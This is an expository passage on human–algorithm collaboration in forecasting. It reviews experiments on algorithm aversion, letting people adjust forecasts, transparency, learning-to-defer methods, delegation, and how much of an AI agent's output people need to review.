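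Petropoulos and Siemsen then simulated 1,000 series for each combination of length and noise. For short series with a trend or seasonal pattern, their criterion picked the correct model more often than AICc or validation did. For longer series with a trend, the difference was negligible. AICc did best when the data had neither trend nor seasonality, because the new criterion and validation more often chose a model that was too complex. The criterion, which automates human judgement, therefore shares the human tendency to find patterns in noise.

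The simulated patterns were fixed and regular, and the researchers expect smaller differences on real data. They also tested the criterion on real series and report that it can improve forecasts. If that holds up, there is less reason for people to choose between models by eye, since the software can apply the same test to every product each night. However, the software cannot reproduce what people know from outside the sales record.

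### What users want, and what agents change

Accuracy is only one reason why people still choose the model themselves. Petropoulos and colleagues describe managers who override automatic selection because they believe they understand the business better, because others judge them on the forecasts, or because the software switches models between planning rounds and the forecasts change shape for no obvious reason. The textbook chapter *Human judgment* reports from laboratory experiments that choosing the model can also make people more willing to accept its forecast.

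In a 2025 article in Foresight, Paul Goodwin, who has studied judgement in forecasting for decades, found that few firms had adopted automatic method selection, that spreadsheets still seemed to be the most common forecasting software, and that people intervened far too often. In many companies, then, the realistic alternative to automatic selection is a spreadsheet that someone set up years ago, and people rarely choose methods as carefully as they did in the experiments.

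Data scientists have reservations about automation too. Wang and colleagues, all at IBM Research, surveyed people at a multinational IT company who had worked on data science or machine-learning projects (the paper gives the number as both 217 and 239). They divided such projects into ten stages, from gathering requirements to monitoring a finished model, and automation into five levels, from none to full. The level people wanted varied significantly with the stage and with their own role. Wang and colleagues conclude that users do not need the whole process automated.

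This is evidence about preferences at one company in 2021. People may want to keep a task that software does better, or be glad to hand over one where their knowledge matters. But the finding that preferences differ by stage fits the other evidence. A data scientist can let AutoML search thousands of settings and still insist on deciding what the model should predict and which errors matter most.

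Language models make that boundary harder to keep. In the same 2025 issue of *Foresight*, Ryan Fattini and Ryan Young propose a conversational system that lets users generate and refine forecasts without deep technical knowledge. An AI agent that receives a spreadsheet and a request to "forecast chair sales" can go further and settle most of Rice's problem by itself. It may decide which features of the data matter, which methods to try, which error measure to use and which method to select. The planner used to make some of those decisions by setting up the program.

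None of the experiments above measured how often analysts notice, question or change a method an agent has chosen, and their results are hard to apply to that situation. Participants avoided the worst model after looking at forecasts from all four. Someone who receives a single forecast has nothing to compare it with, and may not realise there was a choice. To compare methods, the planner can ask the agent for the forecasts it rejected, their errors on last year's sales, and the naive forecast for the same months. She would still have to check that the agent ran those comparisons correctly.

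## How control over an algorithm affects its use

A planner can ignore a forecast even when her program has picked a good model. She may enter her own number every week or keep using an old spreadsheet. A more accurate model helps the company only if she uses it, so researchers have looked for ways to make people more willing to use algorithms. One way is to give people some control over the algorithm.

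The experiments distinguish two kinds of control. Outcome control lets a user change or reject what an algorithm produces, such as by raising a forecast of 4,000 chairs to 4,200. Process control lets a user influence how the algorithm is built, such as which data or learning method it uses.

### Algorithm aversion as an experimental finding

*Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst's doctoral dissertation, reports that people are especially reluctant to use an algorithmic forecaster after seeing it perform, even when they have seen it beat a human. They lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

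Consumers may avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found evidence for this in seven pre-registered studies. Telling consumers that an algorithm could learn reduced their aversion.

Other experiments have found no aversion to algorithms, or a preference for them. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred an algorithm's advice to other people's when they estimated someone's weight or forecast a song's rank. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* reports an online forecasting experiment with 87 participants that did not confirm aversion even immediately after bad advice, though a sample this small could miss a moderate effect. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2022), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, suggest one reason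 for the mixed results. In many experiments, participants did not know how accurate the algorithm was or how well they would do themselves, so their choices depended on guesses about both.

Researchers also measure algorithm aversion in different ways. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counts any rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion. In an aeroplane identification task, the rate was 45.1 per cent among the general public and 44.4 per cent among participants from the United States Military Academy. This definition is closer to that of underreliance, because it includes people who would have rejected the same advice from a colleague.

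### Letting people change the forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, suspected that people dislike an algorithm's rigidity as well as its errors. Participants in their earlier work thought that algorithms were better at weighing information consistently but that people were better at detecting exceptions. Someone who believes this may reject an algorithm she knows is better on average, because she could not intervene in an unusual case.

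To test the idea, the researchers asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict the percentile ranks, from 1 to 100, of 20 real high school students on a mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers told them that a statistical model used the same facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

Before forecasting, most participants had to choose between using the model and using their own judgement for all 20 students. One group could not change the model's forecasts if they chose it. Another could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could change 10 of the 20 by any amount. Those who turned the model down never saw its forecasts. A fourth group did not have to choose. They saw every forecast and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

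Only 32 per cent of participants chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76 per cent of those who could adjust each forecast and 73 per cent of those who could overrule half of them. Dietvorst and colleagues then recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In Study 2, 1,040 people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Study 3 repeated the student task with 816 people and different limits on adjustment.

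| Study and permitted change | Chose the model without changes (%) | Chose it with changes (%) | Average error compared with the no-change group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: up to 10 percentiles each | 32 | 76 | Lower |
| 1: overrule 10 of 20 | 32 | 73 | Lower |
| 2: up to 5 ranks each | 47 | 75 | Slightly lower, but not statistically significant |
| 2: overrule 10 of 20 | 47 | 77 | About the same |
| 3: up to 10 percentiles each | 47 | 71 | Lower |
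| 3: up to 5 percentiles each | 47 | 71 | Lower |
| 3: up to 2 percentiles each | 47 | 68 | Lower |

In Study 1, forecasts improved because more people used the model. The people who could not change it were no worse at forecasting, but more of them relied on their own judgement, which was much more likely to produce very large errors. Those who accepted the model also tended to change its forecasts less than they were allowed to. People who could move forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by 4.71 on average, and only 39 per cent of those allowed 10 overrides used them all.

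In Study 2, letting people overrule 10 of the model's forecasts raised the share who chose it by 30 percentage points but did not make the group's forecasts more accurate. Some of those who accepted the model made large changes to its forecasts. Those who turned it down had an average error of 9.02 ranks, compared with 7.70 for people who turned down a model that could not be changed. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that the few who refuse even a model they can change may be more careless forecasters.

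In Study 3, how much people could change the algorithm's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. Almost as many chose it with a limit of 2 percentiles as with a limit of 10, and those who accepted the tighter limit changed forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. People seem to have wanted some control rather than a lot of it. But the experiment does not rule out a small difference between the limits, and limits of 1 or 20 percentiles might produce different results.

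These study numbers come from the working paper, which has four studies. The version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* published in 2018 has three, and its Study 2 tests different limits.

### Willingness, satisfaction and accuracy

A company that wants to let planners change forecasts has to weigh wider use of the model against the damage their changes may do. Let M be the model's average error, H the average error of people forecasting alone, and c the amount that people's changes add to the model's error. Let u₀ be the share who use the model when they can't change it, and u₁ the share who use it when they can. The average error is then:

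- without changes: u₀M + (1 − u₀)H
- with changes: u₁(M + c) + (1 − u₁)H

Allowing changes lowers the average error when

(u₁ − u₀)(H − M) > u₁c

Suppose planners are off by 60 chairs on their own and the program is off by 40 (both figures are invented). With the shares from Study 1, 0.32 and 0.76, the left side is 0.44 × 20 = 8.8. Dividing by 0.76 gives about 11.6, so allowing changes is worthwhile if they add fewer than about 12 chairs to the program's error. The calculation assumes that people who accept the program are as good at forecasting as people who refuse it. Study 2 gives some reason to doubt this.

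If the company can require everyone to use the program, u₀ and u₁ are both 1 and the left side is zero. Changes then reduce error only if c is negative, which means planners improve the forecasts. The case for control in these experiments therefore depends on people being free to refuse the algorithm.

In Study 4, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 online participants to one of three methods for making 10 forecasts: using a model's forecasts unchanged, adjusting them by up to 10 percentiles, or using them freely. People who had to use the model unchanged were more accurate than those who used it freely, but less satisfied. When participants learned how large their errors had been, only those who had to use the model unchanged became significantly less satisfied with their method and less confident in it.

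A survey of satisfaction would have favoured letting people use the model freely, although this produced larger errors. Satisfaction still matters to a company, because people who dislike a program may stop using it. Having some control also seems to have made participants more willing to give it up later. When they chose a method for 10 more forecasts, 30 per cent of those who had been able to change the model's forecasts chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 per cent of those who had been forced to use it unchanged.

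For these later forecasts, all participants could choose the model alone or their own judgement alone. The researchers also offered some participants limited adjustment and others free use. People offered limited adjustment made smaller errors than those offered free use. Those who chose limited adjustment were off by 17.90 percentiles on average, compared with 20.25 for those who chose free use and 24.50 for those who relied on their own judgement. Those who chose the model alone were off by 18.20, and the difference between this and limited adjustment was small enough to be chance.

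But a tight limit may not suit real forecasting. In the experiments, the model included all the facts that participants saw, so they had little basis for a large correction. A planner may know that a hotel chain is about to order 2,000 chairs, and a 5 per cent limit would stop her from including the order in the forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study of supply chain companies by Fildes and colleagues, in which experts' large adjustments reduced errors while their small ones didn't help. They suggest that it may be better in that setting to allow unlimited changes to a few forecasts, even though this did not reliably improve accuracy in their own experiments. A company could do this by letting a planner overrule the model's forecasts for a few products each week if she gives a reason that is missing from the data.

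### Control over how the algorithm is built

The planner could also influence the program before it makes a forecast, by choosing between a seasonal model and a neural network or deciding whether the program should use weather data. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a second paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this kind of control, known as process control, with participants recruited online through Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They also repeated an earlier study of outcome control to compare the two.

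Choosing the training algorithm reduced people's aversion to algorithms, but changing the inputs did not, so taking part in building an algorithm does not by itself explain why people accept it. Giving people both process control and outcome control reduced aversion no more than giving them only one. This is consistent with Study 3, where people wanted some control but cared little about how much, although having two kinds of control is different from having more of one kind.

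Letting planners choose the algorithm may not reduce forecast accuracy much, since people in earlier experiments chose between forecasting models about as well as a standard automatic rule on some measures. Planners often know which data are missing or misleading, so a company has good reason to ask them about inputs even if that makes them no more willing to use the forecast.

The replication only partly confirmed the earlier findings on outcome control, and Cheng and Chouldechova note problems of reproducibility. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, an earlier workshop version, discusses the difficulty of replicating such studies with online workers. The baseline also varied between Dietvorst and colleagues' own experiments. In the same student task, with no changes allowed, 32 per cent of participants chose the model in the laboratory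 and 47 per cent did online. The two experiments also paid different bonuses, so the gap cannot be attributed to the participants alone. A firm's own staff may therefore choose a model at a different rate from the participants in any one study.

### Showing how the model works

If people reject an algorithm because they cannot see how it reaches its answer, explaining it might increase its use as much as giving them control over it, or more. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 280 participants recruited through Prolific, who predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day.

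Bohlen and colleagues used a generalized additive model, which calculates a separate effect for each factor and adds the effects together:

predicted rentals = β₀ + f₁(temperature) + f₂(time of day) + …

Here β₀ is a starting value and each f is a curve the model learned from the data. Because the effects are separate, a chart can show exactly how much a temperature of 25 degrees adds to the prediction. About half the participants saw such charts before they started. All participants learned that the model was off by about 80 bicycles on average.

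Control again increased use of the model. Of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9 per cent chose the model, compared with 51.1 per cent of those who had to accept its predictions unchanged or do without them. Transparency made little difference, as 63.9 per cent chose the model after seeing the charts and 60.2 per cent chose it without them, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

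Participants who saw the charts also made slightly smaller errors, 108.8 bicycles against 115.9, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect this small. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that transparency helps, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit. The researchers also tested only one form of explanation, a set of general charts shown once, and did not measure whether participants studied them. Explaining each prediction when the user has to decide whether to change it might work better.

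Transparency could also reduce harmful changes, as it did in Feddersen's experiment, a benefit that the choice of model doesn't capture. Seeing how the program treats holidays may not make a planner any keener to use it, but she might stop adding a holiday effect that the program already includes.

Average errors were 128.3 bicycles for people who could not change the model's predictions, 109.5 for those who could make limited changes and 100.0 for those who could use the predictions freely. In Study 4, free use did worse than limited adjustment, but the difference between the two was not significant here. Everyone in the free-use group also saw the predictions, while people in the limited group who turned down the model did not. All three averages were worse than the model's own error, which the researchers put at about 80. Of the 68 people who beat the model, 67 had access to its predictions,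 which suggests that people correct a forecast more successfully than they produce one from scratch.

Bohlen and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Sele and Chugunova whose subtitle describes a possible drawback of adding a person: "Increasing uptake, but decreasing accuracy of automated decision-making". *Interaction Context is Key*, a meta-analysis of 32 experimental studies, found that interventions reduced algorithm aversion by a modest average of 0.23 on a standardized scale. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm had a larger effect (0.55) than changes to the algorithm or to the people using it.

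### When the algorithm is poor

Dietvorst and colleagues used models that generally forecast better than their participants, so persuading more people to use them tended to reduce errors. If a program forecasts worse than the planner, H − M in the inequality above is negative, and the average forecast gets worse as the planner becomes more willing to use the program.

Tse and colleagues examined how people respond to good and poor algorithms in an online experiment with 288 Osaka University students in December 2020. For each unnamed stock, participants saw a year of prices and forecast the price 30 days later. They then saw an algorithm's forecast and submitted a final forecast. For some stocks, they had to choose either their own first forecast or the algorithm's. For others, they could submit any number, which gave them full control over the outcome.

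Half the students had a good algorithm, with an average error of 4.9 per cent, and the other half had a poor one, with an average error of 18.4 per cent. The researchers told each student the average error of their algorithm. Some students also practised on 10 stocks and learned how well they had done, and some of these also saw the algorithm's results on the same stocks. Students' errors in practice averaged about 8 per cent, worse than the good algorithm but better than the poor one.

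Tse and colleagues measured reliance by how far people moved towards the algorithm:

shift rate = (final forecast − initial forecast) / (algorithm's forecast − initial forecast)

If a planner first expects to sell 400 chairs, sees a program's forecast of 500 and settles on 450, her shift rate is 0.5. A rate of 0 means she kept her own figure, and 1 means she adopted the program's.

Students who could submit any number but had not practised moved about halfway towards the algorithm's forecast, whether the algorithm was good (an average shift rate of 0.515) or poor (0.469). Each student knew only one algorithm's error rate and could not tell whether 18.4 per cent was better or worse than they could do themselves. Even without practice, students who had to choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's relied more on the good algorithm (0.624) than on the poor one (0.476). The two tasks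 used different stocks, so this comparison does not show that freedom to adjust made students less responsive to the algorithm's quality.

Among students who could submit any number, practice that taught them how accurate their own forecasts were reduced the shift rate for the poor algorithm from 0.469 to 0.171. For the good algorithm, the rate fell from 0.515 to 0.435, which was not statistically significant. People with control can therefore learn to discount a poor algorithm, but they need to know how well they forecast without it.

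Even after practice, students relied too much on the poor algorithm. When those who knew only their own results had to pick one forecast, its advice raised their average error from 6.55 to 7.82 per cent. Without practice, the error rose from 8.16 to 10.28 per cent. When students could submit any number, their final forecasts were also worse than their initial ones. Tse and colleagues conclude that excessive reliance on algorithms, like aversion to them, deserves concern, at least in some domains. The experiment had no group that was required to accept the algorithm's forecasts, so it cannot show whether control increases reliance on bad algorithms. It does show that people who can change a bad forecast do not always correct it.

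### Trading control for better results

People may also accept less control if they expect something in return. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments with 841 participants on financial and romantic decisions. Participants compared an algorithm with a human decision-maker, and the descriptions varied in how much say the participant would keep and how good the results would be.

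Researchers found limited evidence that people are averse to algorithms by default. Both control and benefits affected which decision-maker people preferred, and the weight they gave each depended on the context. A planner might therefore accept a forecast they can't change for cushions if it clearly reduces waste, but insist on being able to change the forecast for the company's main product.

These experiments concern preferences between described options, and Schaap and colleagues cite research in which a stated preference for human advice did not predict whether people used it. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how often a planner will override a program she works with every week, and none of whether her overrides make the forecasts more accurate. To find out, a company can save the program's original figure, the planner's final figure and the actual sales for every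 product. After a few months, the difference between the program's average error and the planner's is an estimate of c, which the company can calculate separately for large and small changes before deciding which to allow.

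## Deciding case by case whether the person or the system acts

A planner who reviews every forecast spends much of her time on figures that need no change. She could instead handle only the products she is likely to forecast better than the program, and leave the rest to it. This is called deferral if the program decides which of them handles each product, and delegation if the planner decides.

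### The deferral rule

For each case, the system estimates the probability that its own answer is wrong and the probability that the person's answer would be wrong. It multiplies both by the cost of a wrong answer, adds the cost of the person's time to the human route, and passes the case on if the human route still costs less. Write e_M(x) for the system's probability of error on case x, e_H(x) for the person's, L for the cost of an error and c for the cost of the person's time. The system defers when

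L·e_H(x) + c < L·e_M(x)

which is the same as

e_M(x) − e_H(x) > c/L

Suppose either the program or the planner must decide whether to reorder each product. A wrong decision costs £50 and the planner's time costs £6 per product, so c/L is 6/50, or 0.12. If the program has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about a new parasol and the planner has a 20 per cent chance, the gap is 0.20, which is more than 0.12, so the program should defer to her. If the chances are 15 and 10 per cent, the gap is only 0.05 and the program should decide by itself. The planner is still more accurate, but deferring to her would save only £2.50 on average, which is less than the £6 her time costs.

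In an older method, rejection learning, the system declines to answer when its confidence is too low, and every declined case carries the same fixed penalty. C. K. Chow studied the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1957 and 1970. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) extended the idea to take account of whoever receives the declined cases, and called the result learning to defer. In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under rejection learning, it would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues proved that rejection learning is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

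### A worked example

The garden furniture company sells 1,000 products. On the 600 established ones, the program makes the right decision 95 per cent of the time and the planner 85 per cent. On the 400 new ones, the program is right 60 per cent of the time and the planner 80 per cent. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Who decides | Right on 600 established products | Right on 400 new products | Right overall |
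|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 570 | 240 | 81.0% |
| Planner alone | 510 | 320 | 83.0% |
| Program for established products, planner for new ones | 570 | 320 | 89.0% |
| The same split, with 30 per cent of each group misrouted at random | 552 | 296 | 84.8% |

Perfect routing between the groups beats the planner alone by 6 percentage points. Misrouting 30 per cent of the products removes 4.2 of those points. It also increases the planner's workload from 400 products to 460, of which 180 are established and 280 are new.

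If each party's skill stays the same and r is the share of cases misrouted, overall accuracy is 89 − 14r per cent. Routing is less accurate than the planner alone once r exceeds about 43 per cent, and routing by coin toss gives 82 per cent. Most of the benefit of combining the two therefore depends on how well someone sorts the cases.

### Training a system to defer

In practice nobody hands the program two neat groups with known error rates. It has to learn them from past cases that include the correct answer and the person's own decision. Madras and colleagues trained a model with two outputs, a prediction and a decision about whether to pass. In simplified notation, training minimises

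total loss = Σ [(1 − sᵢ)·ℓ(yᵢ, mᵢ) + sᵢ·ℓ(yᵢ, hᵢ) + sᵢ·γ]

Here sᵢ is 1 if the model passes case i to the person and 0 if it keeps it, yᵢ is the correct answer, mᵢ is the model's prediction, hᵢ is the person's, ℓ is the penalty for a bad prediction and γ is an extra penalty for each case passed. The total penalty counts the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the person's mistakes on the cases it passes. A yes-or-no decision is hard to train by small adjustments, so the model learns a probability of passing each case. In use, it passes a case when that probability exceeds 0.5.

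A simpler method sets two thresholds on a finished model's score and passes every case between them to the person. This did about as well when the person was highly accurate. But it used only the score, so it could not adjust to a person who was reliable on some kinds of case and unreliable on others.

In these tests, Madras and colleagues used data on criminal defendants and on patients, and simulated the human decision-maker with a second model that had extra information. In one test, they flipped 30 per cent of the simulated person's answers about younger defendants, or about male patients, which made it less accurate overall than the main model. The best deferring models still did better than the main model or the simulated person alone, and they passed the simulated person more cases from the groups where it was reliable. The result supports the method when a person's weaknesses follow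 a stable pattern that the model can learn, but real people's weaknesses may be less regular.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, looked for a loss that is easier to optimise and still leads to the right rule. They treated "defer" as one more label. A program that chooses between "reorder" and "hold" would have three outputs, whose probabilities add up to 1. For each training case, the loss is

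−log p(correct label) − [person right]·log p(defer)

where the bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. When the person was wrong, the second term vanishes and the model learns only to give the correct label. When the person was right, the model can reduce the loss by raising the probability of the correct label or of "defer", and it has to divide the total between them.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the division settles at

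p(label) = P(label is correct) / (1 + P(person right))

p(defer) = P(person right) / (1 + P(person right))

The denominators are the same, so "defer" gets the highest score exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the model's best label. For a new product in the example, the best label scores 0.60/1.80 = 0.33 and "defer" scores 0.80/1.80 = 0.44, so the program defers. For an established product, the best label scores 0.95/1.85 = 0.51 and "defer" scores 0.85/1.85 = 0.46, so the program decides. This version assumes that the person's time is free, but Mozannar and Sontag's analysis can include a charge for it.

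Learning to predict and to defer together also helps when the model is simple. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases that a single linear model cannot classify well together. If engineers train the model first and add deferral later, it compromises between the groups and does badly on both, whereas a model that learns to predict and defer together can leave one group to the expert and fit the other well.

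However, the guarantee covers only the best possible model of any form, while a company trains one particular kind. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), losses that extend this one lack a stronger property called realizable H-consistency, even with a single expert. Without it, training may miss a perfect combination of predictor and deferral rule even when the chosen kind of model contains one.

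### When people do the routing

Many workplaces let people decide when to use the AI. A planner, for example, opens the program when she feels unsure and otherwise relies on her own judgement. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) tested delegation in both directions on classification tasks, using an AI that was more accurate than the participants. People and the AI together could outperform the AI alone when the AI delegated cases to people, but the combined performance did not improve when people delegated cases to the AI.

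An earlier version of the work, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, rules out algorithm aversion as the explanation for the poor results, because participants tried diligently to follow a delegation strategy that the researchers gave them. Fügener and colleagues attribute the results to a lack of metaknowledge, here meaning knowledge of one's own abilities. Participants could not assess their abilities correctly, so they made mistakes about which cases to keep and which to hand over.

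Either mistake can eliminate the gain in the worked example, even if the planner knows the program's error rates exactly. If she believes she is right on 97 per cent of established products, when the true figure is 85, she keeps them all. She also keeps the new products, where she really is better than the program, so overall accuracy stays at 83 per cent. If she thinks she is right on only half of the new products, she hands everything to the program and accuracy falls to 81 per cent. The rule "delegate when you are unsure" would not help her in either case, because it relies on her misjudgement of her own accuracy.

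The AI in the experiments gained even from working with low-performing participants. This is possible because a person only has to be more accurate than the AI on the cases the deferral rule sends her. A planner who is right on only 65 per cent of new products still beats the program's 60 per cent, so sending her those products raises overall accuracy from 81 to 83 per cent.

Feedback might improve people's delegation. In the stock-price experiment by Tse and colleagues, students who had learned how accurate they were gave less weight to a poor algorithm's advice. A planner would need this feedback by type of product, because her overall score of 83 per cent doesn't show where she is weak. The delegation experiments predate today's language models, and a newer AI may judge its own errors better or worse than the one they tested, but people's difficulty in judging themselves depends less on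 the AI they work with.

### Asking about part of a case

A deferral rule normally hands a whole case to a person, even if the system needs help with only one part of it. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studies a finer division in peer review, where researchers assess each other's papers. It splits a review into ten aspects, including originality, clarity and the rigour of the evidence. A language model scores every aspect, a person judges only a few, and a statistical model combines the two to predict the average score reviewers gave the paper.

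Under a linear model, the value of asking a person about one aspect is roughly

value = β² × V

V is how much people's judgements of that aspect vary in ways the AI's scores cannot predict, and β measures how strongly this leftover variation predicts the final score. If the AI rates every paper's clarity 0.2 higher than people do, subtracting 0.2 recovers the human ratings, so V is close to zero and there is no point in asking a person. If the AI gives nearly every paper 0.7 for rigour while human ratings vary widely, V is large, and asking is worthwhile as long as rigour affects the final score. The size of the disagreement between person and AI is therefore a poor guide to which aspects to ask about.

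Tan and colleagues tested the rule on up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, using three inexpensive language models. With human judgements on three of the ten aspects, the average prediction error was within 0.013 of the error with all ten. Choosing aspects by importance alone, or by disagreement between person and AI, worked substantially worse. The rule picked the same three aspects for every paper, so on these data the benefit came from knowing which aspects to ask people about in general, rather than from adapting the choice to each paper.

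Another language model extracted the "human" judgements from finished reviews, so no reviewer answered three questions in place of ten. Tan and colleagues warn that this probably makes the errors look smaller than they would be in practice. The findings held when the human judgements and the score to be predicted came from different reviewers, but that score still reflected reviewers' opinions of a paper, which may differ from its quality. With a similar design, the planner would be asked whether any competitor has closed and whether a large order is coming, instead of being asked to check the forecast.

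### Testing whether the expert knows something extra

Asking the planner about competitors makes sense only if her answers contain information that the program lacks. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing this by grouping cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart, then checking whether the expert's judgements still predict outcomes within each group.

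Suppose the program forecasts sales of 400 for each of ten products. The planner expects five to do better and five to do worse. If the first five sell 450 on average and the others 350, she has distinguished between products that had the same forecast. With only ten products this could be luck, so a real test needs many more.

Alur and colleagues applied the idea to emergency room doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score, uses nine pieces of information about each patient. The researchers first grouped patients who matched on all nine, so any difference a doctor saw within a group had to come from something the score did not use. But the 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups, most of them too small to show where the doctors helped. The researchers then formed larger groups of patients with the same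 final score. Within most of these groups, the doctors' decisions still correlated with which patients suffered serious complications. This showed that doctors added information to this particular score, but not that they would add to others.

Their general method lies between these two. It starts with a set F of algorithms that the hospital could feasibly use. A group of patients S counts as indistinguishable if, for every algorithm f in F,

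|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

where X is the recorded information, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. The covariance measures how far predictions and outcomes move together. When it is near zero for every f, no algorithm in the set can usefully rank the patients within the group. Using small decision trees as F, the researchers reduced more than 5,000 distinct patient profiles to seven groups, and found that doctors' judgements added information beyond any such tree. A hospital could then ask for a doctor's opinion in the groups where it helps and use the score in the others.

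The test can justify keeping an expert who is less accurate than the algorithm on average, because it measures what the expert adds to the algorithm. But the result depends on F. A larger model, or one that also uses the doctors' notes, might capture some of what only the doctors knew in 2024, so the hospital would have to run the test again.

### The AI as coordinator

An AI agent can do more than sort cases. In *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), it runs a whole task and calls on a person when needed. The agent has a profile of what the person can do, knows and has authority to approve. It breaks the task into steps and asks the person for judgement, private information or permission at particular points. The paper's name refers to the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI agents call outside software tools, because the agent calls on the person through a similar interface.

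Tang and colleagues compared two arrangements with 32 people, half planning trips and half writing story outlines. In one, the agent coordinated the work and called on the person, and in the other, the person led and used the AI as a tool. Each person worked for 15 minutes under each arrangement, in varying order, and both arrangements used GPT-4o. They report better performance when the agent coordinated, and a lower perceived workload on tasks where the AI had the advantage.

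This fits Fügener and colleagues' finding that delegation worked only from the AI to people, and extends it to longer tasks. The result is weaker evidence about who should coordinate, because the agent's instructions also covered how to talk to people, including encouragement, humour and emoji, and some of the benefit may come from that. The sample was small, the participants were aged 21 to 35, and GPT-4o is now several generations old.

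The profiles also came from a questionnaire in which participants rated themselves. If people misjudge their abilities as badly as they did in the delegation experiments, the agent will ask them for the wrong things. An agent that recorded how each person's earlier answers turned out would have a better basis for deciding what to ask them.

### How much of an agent's output needs review

A company that uses an AI agent may want to know what share of the agent's work people have to review for the people and the agent together to reach a given accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at the company Scale AI, gives two figures on this question, 39.2 and 29.6 per cent. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment.

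In their case study, agents audited hospital records. An agent might have to establish whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, then give a verdict and state its confidence as a percentage. Verdicts above a confidence threshold stand without review, and a person reviews the rest. If c is the share that stands, a the accuracy of those verdicts and aₕ the reviewers' success rate, the reliability of the whole is

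R = c·a + (1 − c)·aₕ

Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's threshold on 375 cases and tested it on another 375. An agent qualified only if a cautious lower estimate of R reached the target of 76 per cent. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8 per cent of the first set of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5 per cent. Yet to qualify, GPT-5.4 needed 39.2 per cent of its cases reviewed, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6 per cent.

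The difference came from how well each agent's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The published figures imply that Sonnet 5 was right on about 84 per cent of the verdicts that were accepted without review, and GPT-5.4 on about 78 per cent. In the worked example's terms, Sonnet 5 misrouted fewer cases.

Nobody reviewed the cases that the agents passed on, so the researchers calculated these percentages by assuming that reviewers would resolve 90 per cent of them correctly. They also calculated the lowest success rate at which each agent would still qualify. Sonnet 5's threshold would work if reviewers were right 67.7 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.4's would work only if they were right at least 80.5 per cent of the time. If reviewers were right 75 per cent of the time, the company could use Sonnet 5 with its threshold but not GPT-5.4 with its own. The assumption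 also meant that no arrangement in the study could exceed 90 per cent, however good the agent was.

The figures of 39.2 and 29.6 per cent are also not the smallest possible amounts of review. The researchers added a safety margin of 5 points when choosing thresholds, and agents tend to state the same few confidence values, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. Both arrangements overshot the target, with estimated reliabilities of 82.8 and 85.6 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five distinct values and could qualify only if people reviewed everything. The figures are good evidence that two equally accurate agents can need different amounts of review. However, a company cannot use them to determine what share of its own agent's work to check, and a target of 76 per cent would be too low for many kinds of work.

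### Where the assumptions fail

All these methods need a usable estimate of when the system will be wrong, which is harder to get on a long task. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. An agent or a checking tool had flagged a problem in only 29 of them. An agent that doesn't detect a problem has no basis for passing the work to a person. The sample contains no successful runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often such warnings are correct.

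The person's accuracy is also less stable than the formulas suggest. A planner who receives only new products works on the hardest cases all day and loses practice on the others. Chatrath and colleagues point out that reviewers' success may change with the threshold, because a stricter rule can select harder cases. Her accuracy may also change once she sees the program's suggestion before deciding. If it falls below 60 per cent on new products, sending them to her makes the results worse. The program may not detect this if it relies on old records of her decisions, and it stops receiving new records for established products. Sending a small random sample of products to both the planner and the program would keep both accuracy estimates current, but would duplicate some work. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses the related problem of experts who vary.

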